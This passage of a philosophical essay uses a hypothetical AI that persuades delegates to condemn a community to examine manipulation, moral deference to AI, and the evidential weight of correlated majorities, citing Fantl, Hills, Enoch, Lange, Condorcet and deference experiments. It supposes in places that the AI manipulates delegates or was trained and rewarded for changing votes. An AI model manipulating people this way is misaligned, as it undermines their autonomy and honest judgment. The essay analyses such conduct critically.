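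The disclosure test is the most useful of these rules for the settlement case, but like the hidden-influence account, it misses manipulation done openly. Janice's father could explain exactly what he was doing, and his guilt trip would still work. The test also depends on what makes the AI uncomfortable, so an AI with no scruples about using disgust to persuade would pass.

The organizers could turn it into a real experiment by having a neutral investigator explain the AI's methods to half of the delegates before they vote. Suppose 92% of the delegates who hear no explanation condemn C, but only 60% of those who hear one do. Then about a third of the votes against C in the uninformed group depended on not knowing how the AI had won them. This wouldn't prove that the informed delegates judged better, because some might have rejected sound evidence along with the photographs. If both groups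 condemned C at the same rate, concealing the methods made no difference, but shame or a lie that the investigator missed could still have affected the vote.

### When honest argument works too well

All these tests concern the AI's means, which may be a mistake. People seem to tolerate calm conversation partly because it rarely changes anyone much. They fear brainwashing, with its isolation, exhaustion and repetition, partly because they think it can turn someone into a different person. Suppose the honest AI could do the same in half an hour of polite discussion. A delegate who had defended C for 30 years would ask some good questions and leave wanting C gone. The AI would have told no lies, hidden nothing and exerted no pressure, so by most of the accounts it would have done nothing wrong.

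One reply is that being very persuasive does not in itself wrong anyone. A geometry teacher who convinces every pupil of Pythagoras' theorem wrongs them no more than a less successful teacher does. Brainwashing is wrong because of the confinement and exhaustion, and it would be wrong even if it failed. Sophie Gibert supports this reply by arguing that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The delegates plausibly have a right that the AI not lie to them, but it is hard to see how they could have a right to hear only mediocre arguments. McKenna adds that it is not irrational to change one's mind in response to good arguments from an AI. People do have to take many of the AI's factual claims on trust, but humans also lie and make mistakes.

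Anyone who rejects this reply has to explain what the geometry teacher did differently. They must also accept that a perfectly honest AI should sometimes argue less well than it can, even if the delegates ask for its best case and that case is correct. If C really ruins most of its children's lives, those children could be left living under it because the AI held back.

The objectors could limit their complaint to AIs that would be equally persuasive on either side. The complaint would then no longer apply to the teacher, who couldn't have convinced a careful class that the theorem was false. But it would become the reversibility test, which is about whether the AI's success is evidence for its conclusion. It would also imply that the AI wronged the delegates because of an argument it could have made but didn't.

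One could also object to how hard the AI tries. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and how much a person tries to influence others. A person can be manipulative in this sense even with sound arguments, for example by repeating them to someone who has asked not to hear any more. An AI that kept approaching undecided delegates all week with more good arguments about C would be open to this criticism. The criticism would not apply, though, if the AI needed only one polite conversation to persuade them.

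Those who think effectiveness wrongs nobody must accept that an honest AI could reverse the moral views of an entire population in a month, and no one it had talked to could complain about how it had treated them. C's members could still object to losing their share, but not on the ground that the AI had manipulated the delegates. Defenders of this position can still worry about power. McKenna's main concern is that only a few companies can afford to build such systems, so they could decide which arguments everyone else hears, even if they had good intentions and used only reasons.

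An AI's effectiveness can also be evidence that it did something else wrong. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI manipulated the delegates, and that manipulation would have given it a 50% chance of winning 920 votes. If the honest case against C is weak, an honest AI might have had only a 10% chance of winning that many. The result is then five times as likely with manipulation as without it, so the investigator's estimate should rise from 20% to about 56%. But if the honest case is strong, an honest AI might have had a 40% chance, and the estimate should rise only to about 24%.

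Two investigators who see the same landslide vote can reasonably disagree about whether it suggests manipulation if one already thought the case against C was weak and the other thought it was strong. They would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion of C, such as false claims in the transcripts or training records showing that the AI was rewarded for changing votes.

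## Responding to an argument you can neither refute nor check

Suppose an investigator finds nothing wrong with the AI's methods. A delegate has heard C's advocate, checked the surveys and spent a week on the AI's argument that the harm to C's children outweighs everything in C's favor. Every step seems right, but the AI might have hidden a mistake where no human would look. The delegate can hold firm, move partway toward the AI's conclusion, or defer to the AI.

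### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

People can know that an argument is misleading without knowing where it goes wrong. For example, people who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still trust arithmetic. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl argues that the same is possible with arguments on controversial questions of ethics, politics and religion.

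Failing to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion when the reader would probably have missed a flaw anyway. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 5% chance that C is intolerable. If C is intolerable and the AI's argument is sound, the delegate has a 95% chance of finding no flaw in it. If C is tolerable, the argument must contain a flaw, but an amateur might still have an 80% chance of missing it, compared with 10% for an expert. After finding nothing wrong, the amateur should think there is about a 6% chance that C is intolerable, and the expert about a 33% chance. The amateur therefore has less reason than the expert to change their mind, since they are more likely to miss a flaw.

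This works only if the amateur's own view rests on something they are good at judging. A delegate who has lived next door to C for 20 years may know a lot about how its children are doing but have no idea how to assess a 1,000-step forecast of C's population.

Fantl then argues that people who know an argument is misleading shouldn't approach it with an open mind. He means, roughly, that they shouldn't be willing to become less confident if they spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Someone who knows the conclusion is false has a decisive reason not to let the argument move them.

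Most of the delegates can't use this defense, because they don't know that C is tolerable. A delegate who starts with a credence of 0.3 that C is intolerable is far from knowing that it's tolerable. Fantl's argument would be more useful if the AI made a brilliant case for killing C's members. The delegates know that killing them would be wrong, and they wouldn't have to doubt it just because they had lost a debate.

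### Objections to Fantl

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne doubts that being an amateur can be such an advantage. An amateur might reflect that an expert who found no flaw in the argument would have to become less confident, and that it would be odd to keep a view only because one had skipped the work of becoming an expert. Amateurs may also find their own view obvious, but that sense is reliable only if enough of the relevant evidence has shaped it.

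Fantl answers that the amateur can reason differently. The argument would look good to them even if it were flawed, since they don't really understand it, and an expert could presumably find the mistake. This is reasonable when the argument comes from a human crank, but much less so when it comes from an AI that has already beaten the experts. Fantl accepts that learning of an expert's failure may destroy an amateur's knowledge.

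An amateur's limitations are also a reason to doubt the view they started with. If a clever case against C was bound to look sound to a delegate, so was a clever case for C, and the delegate may have formed their original opinion after hearing one.

Ballantyne's explanation of why people can dismiss some arguments is more useful here. Someone may be unable to fault an article in which tobacco-funded scientists deny that smoking causes cancer, but they can still dismiss it because they know who paid for it and that the great majority of scientists disagree. The delegates could find out what people who had studied C thought of it before the AI began arguing, and who stands to gain from C's share. The AI can't have influenced those earlier opinions, although they may reflect old prejudices.

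A delegate who holds firm also has to decide whether to keep talking. Fantl thinks there is often no good way to discuss a view you are sure is false, because admitting to a closed mind puts the other person on the defensive and hiding it is manipulative. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) agrees that people rarely have to consider such views open-mindedly, but is more hopeful about talking to those who hold them.

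McCormick gives the example of a friend who loses a job, spends months at home on social media and starts to repeat the QAnon conspiracy theory. You can ask how the friend came to believe it, and hope to change their mind, without intending to adopt the belief yourself. Leaving some things unsaid isn't necessarily deception, and the friend might well share the goal of regaining their autonomy. A delegate who is sure that C is tolerable could talk this way with colleagues whom the AI has persuaded.

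Talking with the AI itself raises fewer worries about sincerity, because the delegate can tell it that they want its facts and not its opinion. The danger is that the delegate will change their mind anyway.

### Learning not to trust one's own sense of conviction

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes a way to resist an argument without knowing anything about its subject. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had ever been fooled. The rebuttals to the rebuttals were just as convincing, and the pattern continued for several more rounds.

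Alexander escaped by reading other crackpots. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. In effect, he had applied the reversibility test to himself. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

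A delegate could copy the method in an afternoon by asking the AI for its best case against several other communities, using premises that can't all be true. One case might assume that parents' good intentions matter more than the results for their children, and another that only the results matter. If the delegate finds every case compelling, their feeling of conviction is very weak evidence on questions like this, and they should distrust what they felt about C.

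Alexander uses this defense mainly against notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but thinks most people should use it more widely. He admits it has a drawback, because although people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

### The slaveholder who won't listen

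A slaveholder in 1800 could have used both defenses against an abolitionist. He had grown up finding slavery obviously acceptable, and as an amateur in moral philosophy, he would have expected a clever opponent to out-argue him. He could have agreed that the abolitionist's case made perfect sense and continued to own people.

Fantl can reply that the slaveholder didn't know slavery was acceptable, because it wasn't, and nobody can know something false. His principle therefore never permitted the slaveholder to ignore the argument. Fantl compares the principle to the advice that a dish without peanuts is safe to serve to someone with a peanut allergy, which remains true even though cooks are sometimes wrong about what is in the dish. That is a fair defense of the principle, but it would not have helped the people the slaveholder owned, because he felt as certain as someone who really knew.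 Alexander's advice does worse, since it tells people to fall back on what they already believed, and the slaveholder already believed slavery was acceptable.

Stubborn people have sometimes been right too. A law student commenting beneath Alexander's essay cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. Nearly everyone involved had arguments that seemed very good. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. He was a conservative Catholic whom the commenter considers wrong about almost everything else.

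In the settlement case, either side could use the same defense. The 250 delegates who condemned C from the start could use it to ignore anything C's advocate said.

One way to limit the damage is to resist only the parts of an argument that one can't check. Abolitionists offered philosophy, but also testimony such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 account of his enslavement. A slaveholder who distrusted clever reasoning could still have read that account or listened to the people he enslaved. He also had reason to distrust his own certainty, because he profited from it. The delegates have a similar reason to distrust a verdict against C if they would get to divide C's share.

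### Taking someone's word on a moral question

At the other extreme, a delegate could accept the AI's verdict. Most people would trust a well-informed friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems stranger to believe on a friend's word alone that eating meat is wrong. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) reports that the philosopher Sarah McGrath treats this oddity as a "datum" that a theory of morality has to explain. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses McGrath's puzzle: if there are objective moral truths, some people should be better than others at finding them, and it isn't clear why deferring to those people should look suspicious.

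Hills's explanation is that moral testimony can give people knowledge but usually not understanding. Someone who understands why C is intolerable can explain it in their own words and judge a similar community that differs in some important way. People acquire these abilities by practice. The abilities also matter for acting well. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to has done the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

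Hills accepts that not everyone should try to live up to this ideal. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it. Peter should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly argues that depending on a reliable source may be less than ideal without being bad.

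David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even obligatory. Suppose a delegate gets questions like this right 70% of the time and an adviser gets them right 90% of the time. A delegate who insists on using their own judgment triples the risk of a mistake, from 10% to 30%. If the mistake would deprive C's families of their future, it seems self-indulgent to take that risk for the sake of one's own moral understanding.

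Enoch thinks that deference seems fishy because people's moral feelings normally respond to particular things that are good or bad, not to the abstract fact that something is wrong. A delegate who has only the AI's word that what happens to C's children is wrong can't be appalled by it, because they don't know which part of it is appalling.

Hills objects mostly to what deference does to the delegate, while Enoch defends deference by its effects on everyone else, which matter more for C. But Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser is more likely to be right, and the delegate needs some reason to think so.

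### Deferring without noticing

People may also defer while believing that they have weighed the reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with people in the UK. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. They answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

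In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers that were about 13 points more selfish than those of people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the supposed source had no detectable effect on how much the advice influenced them.

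In the second, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible answers, and the researchers had told it to give the other half useless ones. For example, it advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave everyone competent advice on a dilemma they had already answered. The people who had seen the useless version trusted it less, but its advice changed their answers about as much as it changed the other group's.

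The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Everyone talked with the sensible version and then received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another got only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the message was equally long. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

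The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option. Going by the published averages, good reasons moved people about 10 points, but the difference between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, although the researchers hadn't predicted this. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks badly wrong.

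In a preregistered experiment reported in *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. Participants accepted the advice no more readily when it came with a justification. This was true whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human, so the tendency isn't specific to AI.

The participants' own accounts were a poor guide to why they had changed their answers. In the third experiment, people who saw good reasons were more likely than those who saw none to say that the reasons had made them rethink. But most of the change in their answers seems to have happened without any reasons. A delegate who says "the AI's reasons convinced me" might be right, or they might have deferred to the verdict and then found the reasons satisfying because they already accepted it. Since the delegate would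 probably say the same thing in both cases, the statement is only weak evidence that the reasons convinced them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to C. The laptop dilemma was an everyday choice involving $100, and people might think much harder about a whole community's future. The restated dilemma also mentioned both prices, so participants could see for themselves the main reason to sell online, whereas the AI's case against C would contain facts that most delegates had never heard. And the researchers chose the size of the third experiment to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly eight points, so they could easily have missed a real contribution of three points.

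The organizers could run a version of this experiment by giving some delegates only the AI's verdict. Suppose 25% of delegates condemn C beforehand, 85% do after hearing only the verdict, and 92% do after hearing the full argument. The verdict alone would then account for 60 of the 67 points of change, or about 90%. The organizers could also use Hills's account of understanding and ask delegates about a case the AI never discussed, such as whether C would still be intolerable if its children could leave at 12. A delegate who understands the argument should be able to say why the answer does or doesn't change.

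### Grounds for trust that don't come from the argument

A delegate who realizes they have deferred to the AI doesn't necessarily have a reason to withdraw their agreement. A patient who defers to a doctor relies on medical exams, licensing and the doctor's record, none of which depends on how well the doctor talks. The AI's eloquence doesn't provide that kind of independent evidence. If a delegate trusts the AI because its argument was impressive, and accepts the argument because they trust the AI, their reasoning is circular.

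In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should not replace their own reasons with the answer of an AI that has shown itself more reliable than they are in some field. The case for replacing them is that mixing in a less reliable judgment would only make users less accurate. Lange objects that users may wrongly assume such a successful AI has already considered everything they know, and that its mistakes can be hard to spot. Users who abandon their own reasons will also have none left if the AI doesn't give any.

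Lange argues that the AI's answer should instead be treated as one reason among others. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time, a delegate's probability rose from 0.3 to about 0.63 when they added the AI's verdict to their other evidence. It would have risen to 0.8 if they had replaced their own reasons with the verdict. The higher figure would be better only if the AI had already taken into account whatever led the delegate to start at 0.3.

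Lange holds that people should normally give a proven AI a lot of weight, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations. All four could arise with C.

| When to withhold deference | How it could happen with C |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which people have validated the AI. | The AI has an excellent record in medicine and forecasting, but nobody has validated its moral judgments. |
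| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors. | Its verdict on C changes depending on who asks. |
| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees. | Another developer's AI thinks that a right for children to leave would be enough. |
| The user has relevant evidence that the AI may not have considered. | The delegate has worked with people from C's remote settlements. |

Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify for this kind of deference. Some medical imaging systems come close, because researchers have tested them in clinical trials, they do one narrow job, and doctors can question odd results. Developers could similarly test how well an AI analyzes surveys, and a delegate could reasonably defer to a well-tested AI about how many of C's adults are unhappy.

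It seems much harder to validate the AI's judgment that this unhappiness is too much to tolerate. One suggestion is to look at how people's lives go after they follow an adviser's moral advice. That might work for advice about family quarrels, where someone who regrets following it can stop. But in C's case, the lives that matter most are those of its members, and C would have lost its share by the time the results came in.

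A delegate might still give the AI's moral opinion some weight, as they might a thoughtful stranger's. But if hundreds of delegates defer to the same AI, their votes are not independent.

### What to believe and what to do

An argument may make a delegate more confident that C is intolerable without fully convincing them, but they can't cast a partial vote. They can still vote to wait, and whether they should depends on how bad each mistake would be.

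Suppose that excluding C costs 100 if C is in fact tolerable, because nobody can undo it. Waiting costs 10 if C is in fact intolerable. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the delegate's credence that C is intolerable, the expected costs are

Excluding: (1 − p) × 100

Waiting: p × 10

Excluding is better only if 10p > 100(1 − p), so p must be above 100/110, or about 0.91. If children are being harmed in the meantime and the loss from waiting is 50 rather than 10, p only needs to be above 100/150, or about 0.67.

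The delegate who reached 0.63 by adding the AI's verdict to their own evidence should wait, whether the loss from waiting is 10 or 50. One who has reached 0.75 should wait if the loss is 10 and exclude C if it is 50.

The AI's eloquence alone will rarely move anyone past these thresholds. If an AI can persuade most people of either side, the fact that it persuaded a delegate has a likelihood ratio below 2. The delegate would therefore have to start with a probability above 0.83 that C is intolerable to end up above 0.91. Even to get above 0.67, they would have to start above 0.5, already thinking C more likely than not to be intolerable.

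But the AI can also argue about the size of the harms. If it persuades delegates that every month of delay ruins thousands of childhoods, so that the harm from waiting is 50 rather than 10, it lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.67 without making anyone more certain about C. Delegates should therefore check a claim of urgency as carefully as the case against C. They should also ask whether a milder measure would reduce the harm from waiting. If giving C's children a right to leave reduced that harm from 50 to 20, the threshold would rise to 0.83.

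The same arithmetic weakens the slaveholder's excuse, because in his case continuing as before was the more dangerous choice. If keeping people enslaved does 100 units of harm when slavery is wrong, and freeing them does 10 when it isn't, he should free them as soon as he thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that slavery is wrong. He should have freed them even if he distrusted the abolitionist's eloquence and remained fairly sure of his own view.

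Elizabeth Harman rejects this way of deciding in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), arguing that people should do what morality actually requires, however uncertain they are about it. Otherwise, anyone convinced of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. On her view, a slaveholder who was 99% sure that slavery was fine still ought to have freed the people he owned.

Harman is surely right that confidence doesn't excuse him. But a delegate who tries to do what morality actually requires still has to decide what that is, and some of their doubts are about facts, such as how C's children fare as adults. The thresholds help with that decision but don't excuse mistakes. A delegate who votes to exclude C at a credence of 0.95 and is mistaken will still have wronged everyone who lived there.

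## Working out how much evidence the agreement contains

An outsider who hears that 920 of the 1,000 delegates condemned C can't tell how strong this evidence is without knowing how the delegates came to agree. It could be anything from no stronger than one delegate's opinion to nearly conclusive.

### What a thousand independent judges would know

The classic argument for trusting large majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The voters must all have the same chance of being right, which must be more than half. They must also be independent, meaning that learning one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

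Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through the case of three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. All three are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74%. For n voters who are each right with probability p, where n is odd and m is the smallest majority, the general formula is

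P(majority right) = Σ (from h = m to n) [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h)

With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, this comes to about 98%.

If the delegates met Condorcet's conditions, their vote would make it almost certain that C is intolerable. A vote against C from one delegate who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which raises an outsider's credence that C is intolerable from 0.3 to 0.39. The 80 votes for C cancel 80 of the 920 against it, leaving 840, so the combined ratio is 1.5^840, a number with 148 digits.

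That can't be right. Before the AI spoke, 750 delegates did not condemn C. If they all thought C was tolerable, the same calculation would have made it just as certain that morning that C was tolerable. The majority is also too large. Independent delegates who are each right 60% of the time would cast about 600 votes for the correct answer and almost never more than 650. So either this question was far easier for them than most questions, or a common influence moved their votes in the same direction.

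The theorem also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains that this doesn't require objective moral truths. A standard that a society had already worked out for itself would be enough. But if "intolerable" just meant "whatever the delegates condemn", their votes couldn't be evidence that a value system is intolerable.

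### Followers who add nothing

If every delegate repeats the AI's verdict, the majority is right exactly as often as the AI is. In the earlier example, the verdict of an AI that is right 80% of the time raised a credence of 0.3 to about 0.63. The increase should be the same whether one delegate or a thousand repeat the verdict.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, so it is tempting to count each of them as another reliable witness. To see why that is a mistake, let X be the event that the AI judges C intolerable and Y the event that a delegate agrees. As before, I means that C is intolerable and T that it is tolerable. The likelihood ratio for both events together is

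P(X and Y | I) / P(X and Y | T) = [P(X | I) / P(X | T)] × [P(Y | X and I) / P(Y | X and T)]

The first bracket measures how much evidence the AI's verdict provides alone, and the second measures how much the delegate's agreement adds. A delegate who blindly follows the AI agrees whether or not the AI is right, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

The second bracket is still 1 for a delegate who doesn't follow the AI blindly but has the same chance of agreeing with it, say 80%, whether it is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". An AI that could win over 92% of delegates whatever the truth about C would make them all non-discriminating reflectors. Although 80 of them would have said no, and they might each have thought hard about its arguments, an outsider would learn nothing from the total except what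 the AI thought.

Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement adds evidence. They may have reached the conclusion independently, like another eyewitness. Or they may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for objections that the first person hadn't considered, and found that those objections failed. In both cases they had a chance of noticing if the first person was wrong.

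A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. For example, ten delegates might have studied C for themselves before the AI spoke, with seven finding it tolerable and three intolerable. If they are independent and each right 70% of the time, their opinions favor C by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The AI's verdict and the opinions that merely repeat it together count against C by 4 to 1. An outsider who started with a probability of 0.3 that C is intolerable should end up at about 0.05, even though a large majority calls it intolerable.

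### What partial dependence leaves

Most delegates probably fall somewhere between blind followers and independent judges. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people who rely on someone else can still add support if they use their own judgment when they do. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checks Beth's working, or at least checks that she is good at logic, his agreement seems to be some evidence that the answer is right.

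How much evidence the agreement contains depends on how often Chad would have caught a mistake. Suppose a delegate judges the verdicts of the AI that is right 80% of the time, always accepting the correct ones and finding the error in half of the wrong ones. The delegate is twice as likely to agree if the AI is right, so agreement raises the outsider's credence from 0.63 to 0.77. If a second delegate who would catch half of the mistakes the first one missed also agrees, the credence rises to 0.87. If the second delegate would miss exactly the same mistakes as the first, it stays at 0.77.

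A superhuman AI's mistakes may be much harder to find. If each delegate would catch only 5% of them, one delegate's agreement raises the credence from 0.63 to just 0.64. But if the delegates checked separately, about 50 of the 1,000 would find any given mistake. An outsider could therefore learn more from the 80 dissenters than from the 920 who agreed, by asking whether any dissenter has found an error that other people can confirm.

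Barnett accepts Lackey's examples but keeps the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds no evidence. He considers an opinion wholly dependent on another if someone who knew the other could have predicted it with certainty. Chad's agreement with Beth's answer adds evidence if he might have rejected it, but not if everyone already knows that he has vetted Beth and will copy whatever she writes. In that case, his favorable opinion of Beth still counts as evidence, but it would count just as much if he were ill and missed the exam.

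People can be dependent in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell male chicks from female ones by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which they never misapply. If they all say that a chick is male, the probability that it is male is still 90%. The delegates might all judge C by one test that the AI taught them, such as whether children can consent. If they all apply it correctly, their agreement shows what the test implies about C but not whether the test is good.

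Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, goes further than Barnett and argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his main example, about weather forecasts. People who believe whatever a particular meteorologist predicts may know nothing about the weather but may be good at choosing meteorologists. If many sensible people who know the meteorologist's record rely on the forecast, that is a reason to trust it.

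When people trust a weather forecaster, an outsider has reason to trust the forecaster too, because those people can see whether it rained. The delegates have had no comparable way to check the AI's moral judgments, so their trust in it gives an outsider much less reason to share it.

### When following a leader leaves votes independent

Condorcet's theorem requires only that voters be right independently of one another, and Estlund shows that they can be so while following the same opinion leader. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time. Voters A and B are each right 60% of the time, and each agrees with the leader 60% of the time. They are both right 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires.

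The example works for two voters but not for a thousand. Whenever the leader is wrong in it, A and B are either both right or both wrong. If every pair of voters behaved like that, all 1,000 would be wrong at once 10% of the time, so they couldn't be independent. A more realistic version would keep the same percentages but have the voters err independently of one another once the leader has spoken. Each voter would then be right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority of 1,000 such voters would almost always be right when the leader is right and would do no better than a coin toss when the leader is wrong. Overall it would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than the leader alone but short of certainty.

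These voters do better than their leader because they follow the leader only loosely. Estlund finds that when voters agree with a leader more than half the time, their deference is compatible with independence only if they are right at least as often as they agree. If the delegates agree with the AI on 92% of questions like this one and the AI is right on 80%, they can't meet that condition, because even if they rejected its verdict only when it was wrong, they would be right on 88%, which is less than 92%.

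### Common causes

A secret ballot wouldn't make the delegates independent, even if they never spoke to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of common cause that make people right or wrong together. They may have seen the same evidence, learned to think about the question in the same way, or been in the same circumstances, such as a hot and noisy room. An AI that talks to every delegate can supply the evidence and the way of thinking about it, and may also affect their mood.

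Franz Dietrich and Christian List point out that juries break Condorcet's independence condition, because jurors don't observe the crime and all rely on the same body of evidence. If an honest-looking witness lies, the jurors are likely to be wrong together, and adding more jurors won't help.

One way to restore independence is to look only at cases with the same shared evidence, so that any remaining differences between voters come from the voters themselves. But sometimes that evidence is misleading, and people who see it are wrong more often than right, which violates Condorcet's requirement that voters be right more than half the time. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the assumptions that make one plausible make the other implausible.

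Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It assumes that the shared circumstances are more often helpful than misleading. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neither helpful nor misleading. If what the AI shows people points toward the truth on 70% of questions, away from it on 20% and neither way on 10%, even a billion delegates would be right only 75% of the time.

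### Counting the independent opinions

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many independent opinions a group is worth. Each delegate estimates something on a scale, such as how much harm C does, and makes an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two delegates' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the group's average error is then

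(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If m people made unrelated errors, the variance of their average error would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Average correlation (ρ) | 1,000 people count as | 1 million people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a small correlation between people's judgments removes most of the evidence a large group would otherwise provide. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 delegates provide about as much evidence as ten independent people, and adding the other 999,000 barely helps. If about ten independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right roughly 75% of the time.

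The formula assumes that everyone's errors have the same variance and that the outsider gives everyone equal weight. If 900 delegates always make the same error as the AI and the other 100 make unrelated errors, the average correlation is 0.81 and the group counts as 1.2 independent opinions. An outsider who ignored the 900 and asked the other 100 would get 100 independent opinions.

The correlation has to be between errors, not answers. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five-sixths of the time will agree at least two-thirds of the time just because both are reliable. Measuring the correlation between their errors requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which we lack for moral questions, so any value of ρ for them is a guess.

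The formula also leaves out bias. If the AI makes every delegate overestimate the harm C does by 20 points, averaging their estimates won't remove that error, no matter how many independent opinions the group is equivalent to. The formula is also only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes, because two groups with the same average correlation can have different chances of a mistaken majority.

### Why people may agree about morality without being right

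Things other than AI can also make people agree on a moral question. In the August 2025 Forethought essay on whether moral views will converge, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several reasons not to expect today's agreement to last. Most of these are also reasons to doubt that the agreement is strong evidence of moral truth, since they explain why people would agree even if their shared view were wrong.

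Delegates with different values may agree because goods like health serve almost any goal. They might all want C's children to be healthy, some because suffering is bad and others because healthy children grow up to make their own choices. That agreement wouldn't show which of them was right, and it might disappear if C's children were healthy but had never learned to choose.

Pressure to conform can also produce agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention countries that abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Slavery was still wrong, so showing that pressure produced an agreement doesn't refute what people agreed on, but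 the reasons for believing it have to come from something other than the agreement.

People may also agree because they have hardly begun to think. Delegates who grew up with similar moral views and have spent a week on C haven't had time for their views to diverge much. And some ideas spread because they are memorable or hard to stop thinking about, whether or not they are right. A story about one child in C could reach everyone in the hall in an evening because it was shocking.

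The essay is also cautious about the long-term trend toward liberal values. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as moving toward better ones. The trend might have gone another way if a different country had industrialized first or won the Second World War, or it might exist because liberal societies do well in an industrial economy. These possibilities don't show that the trend is a mistake, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that moral views on slavery and the treatment of women have improved. But a delegate can't use history's movement away from communities like C as proof that C is intolerable.

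### Agreement between people who started far apart

Agreement about C would be stronger evidence if it came from people who started with very different moral views and relied on differently trained AI advisers. A shared upbringing or a single persuasive source would not easily explain their agreement, and the truth of the conclusion would be a more plausible explanation.

For instance, five groups from very different moral traditions might each study C with an AI from a different developer. If each group is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, five verdicts against C would have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, which would raise a credence of 0.3 to about 0.97. Those five verdicts would be far stronger evidence than 920 votes that all trace back to one AI. But if the five groups would all make the same mistakes, their verdicts count as one, and the credence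 should rise only to 0.5.

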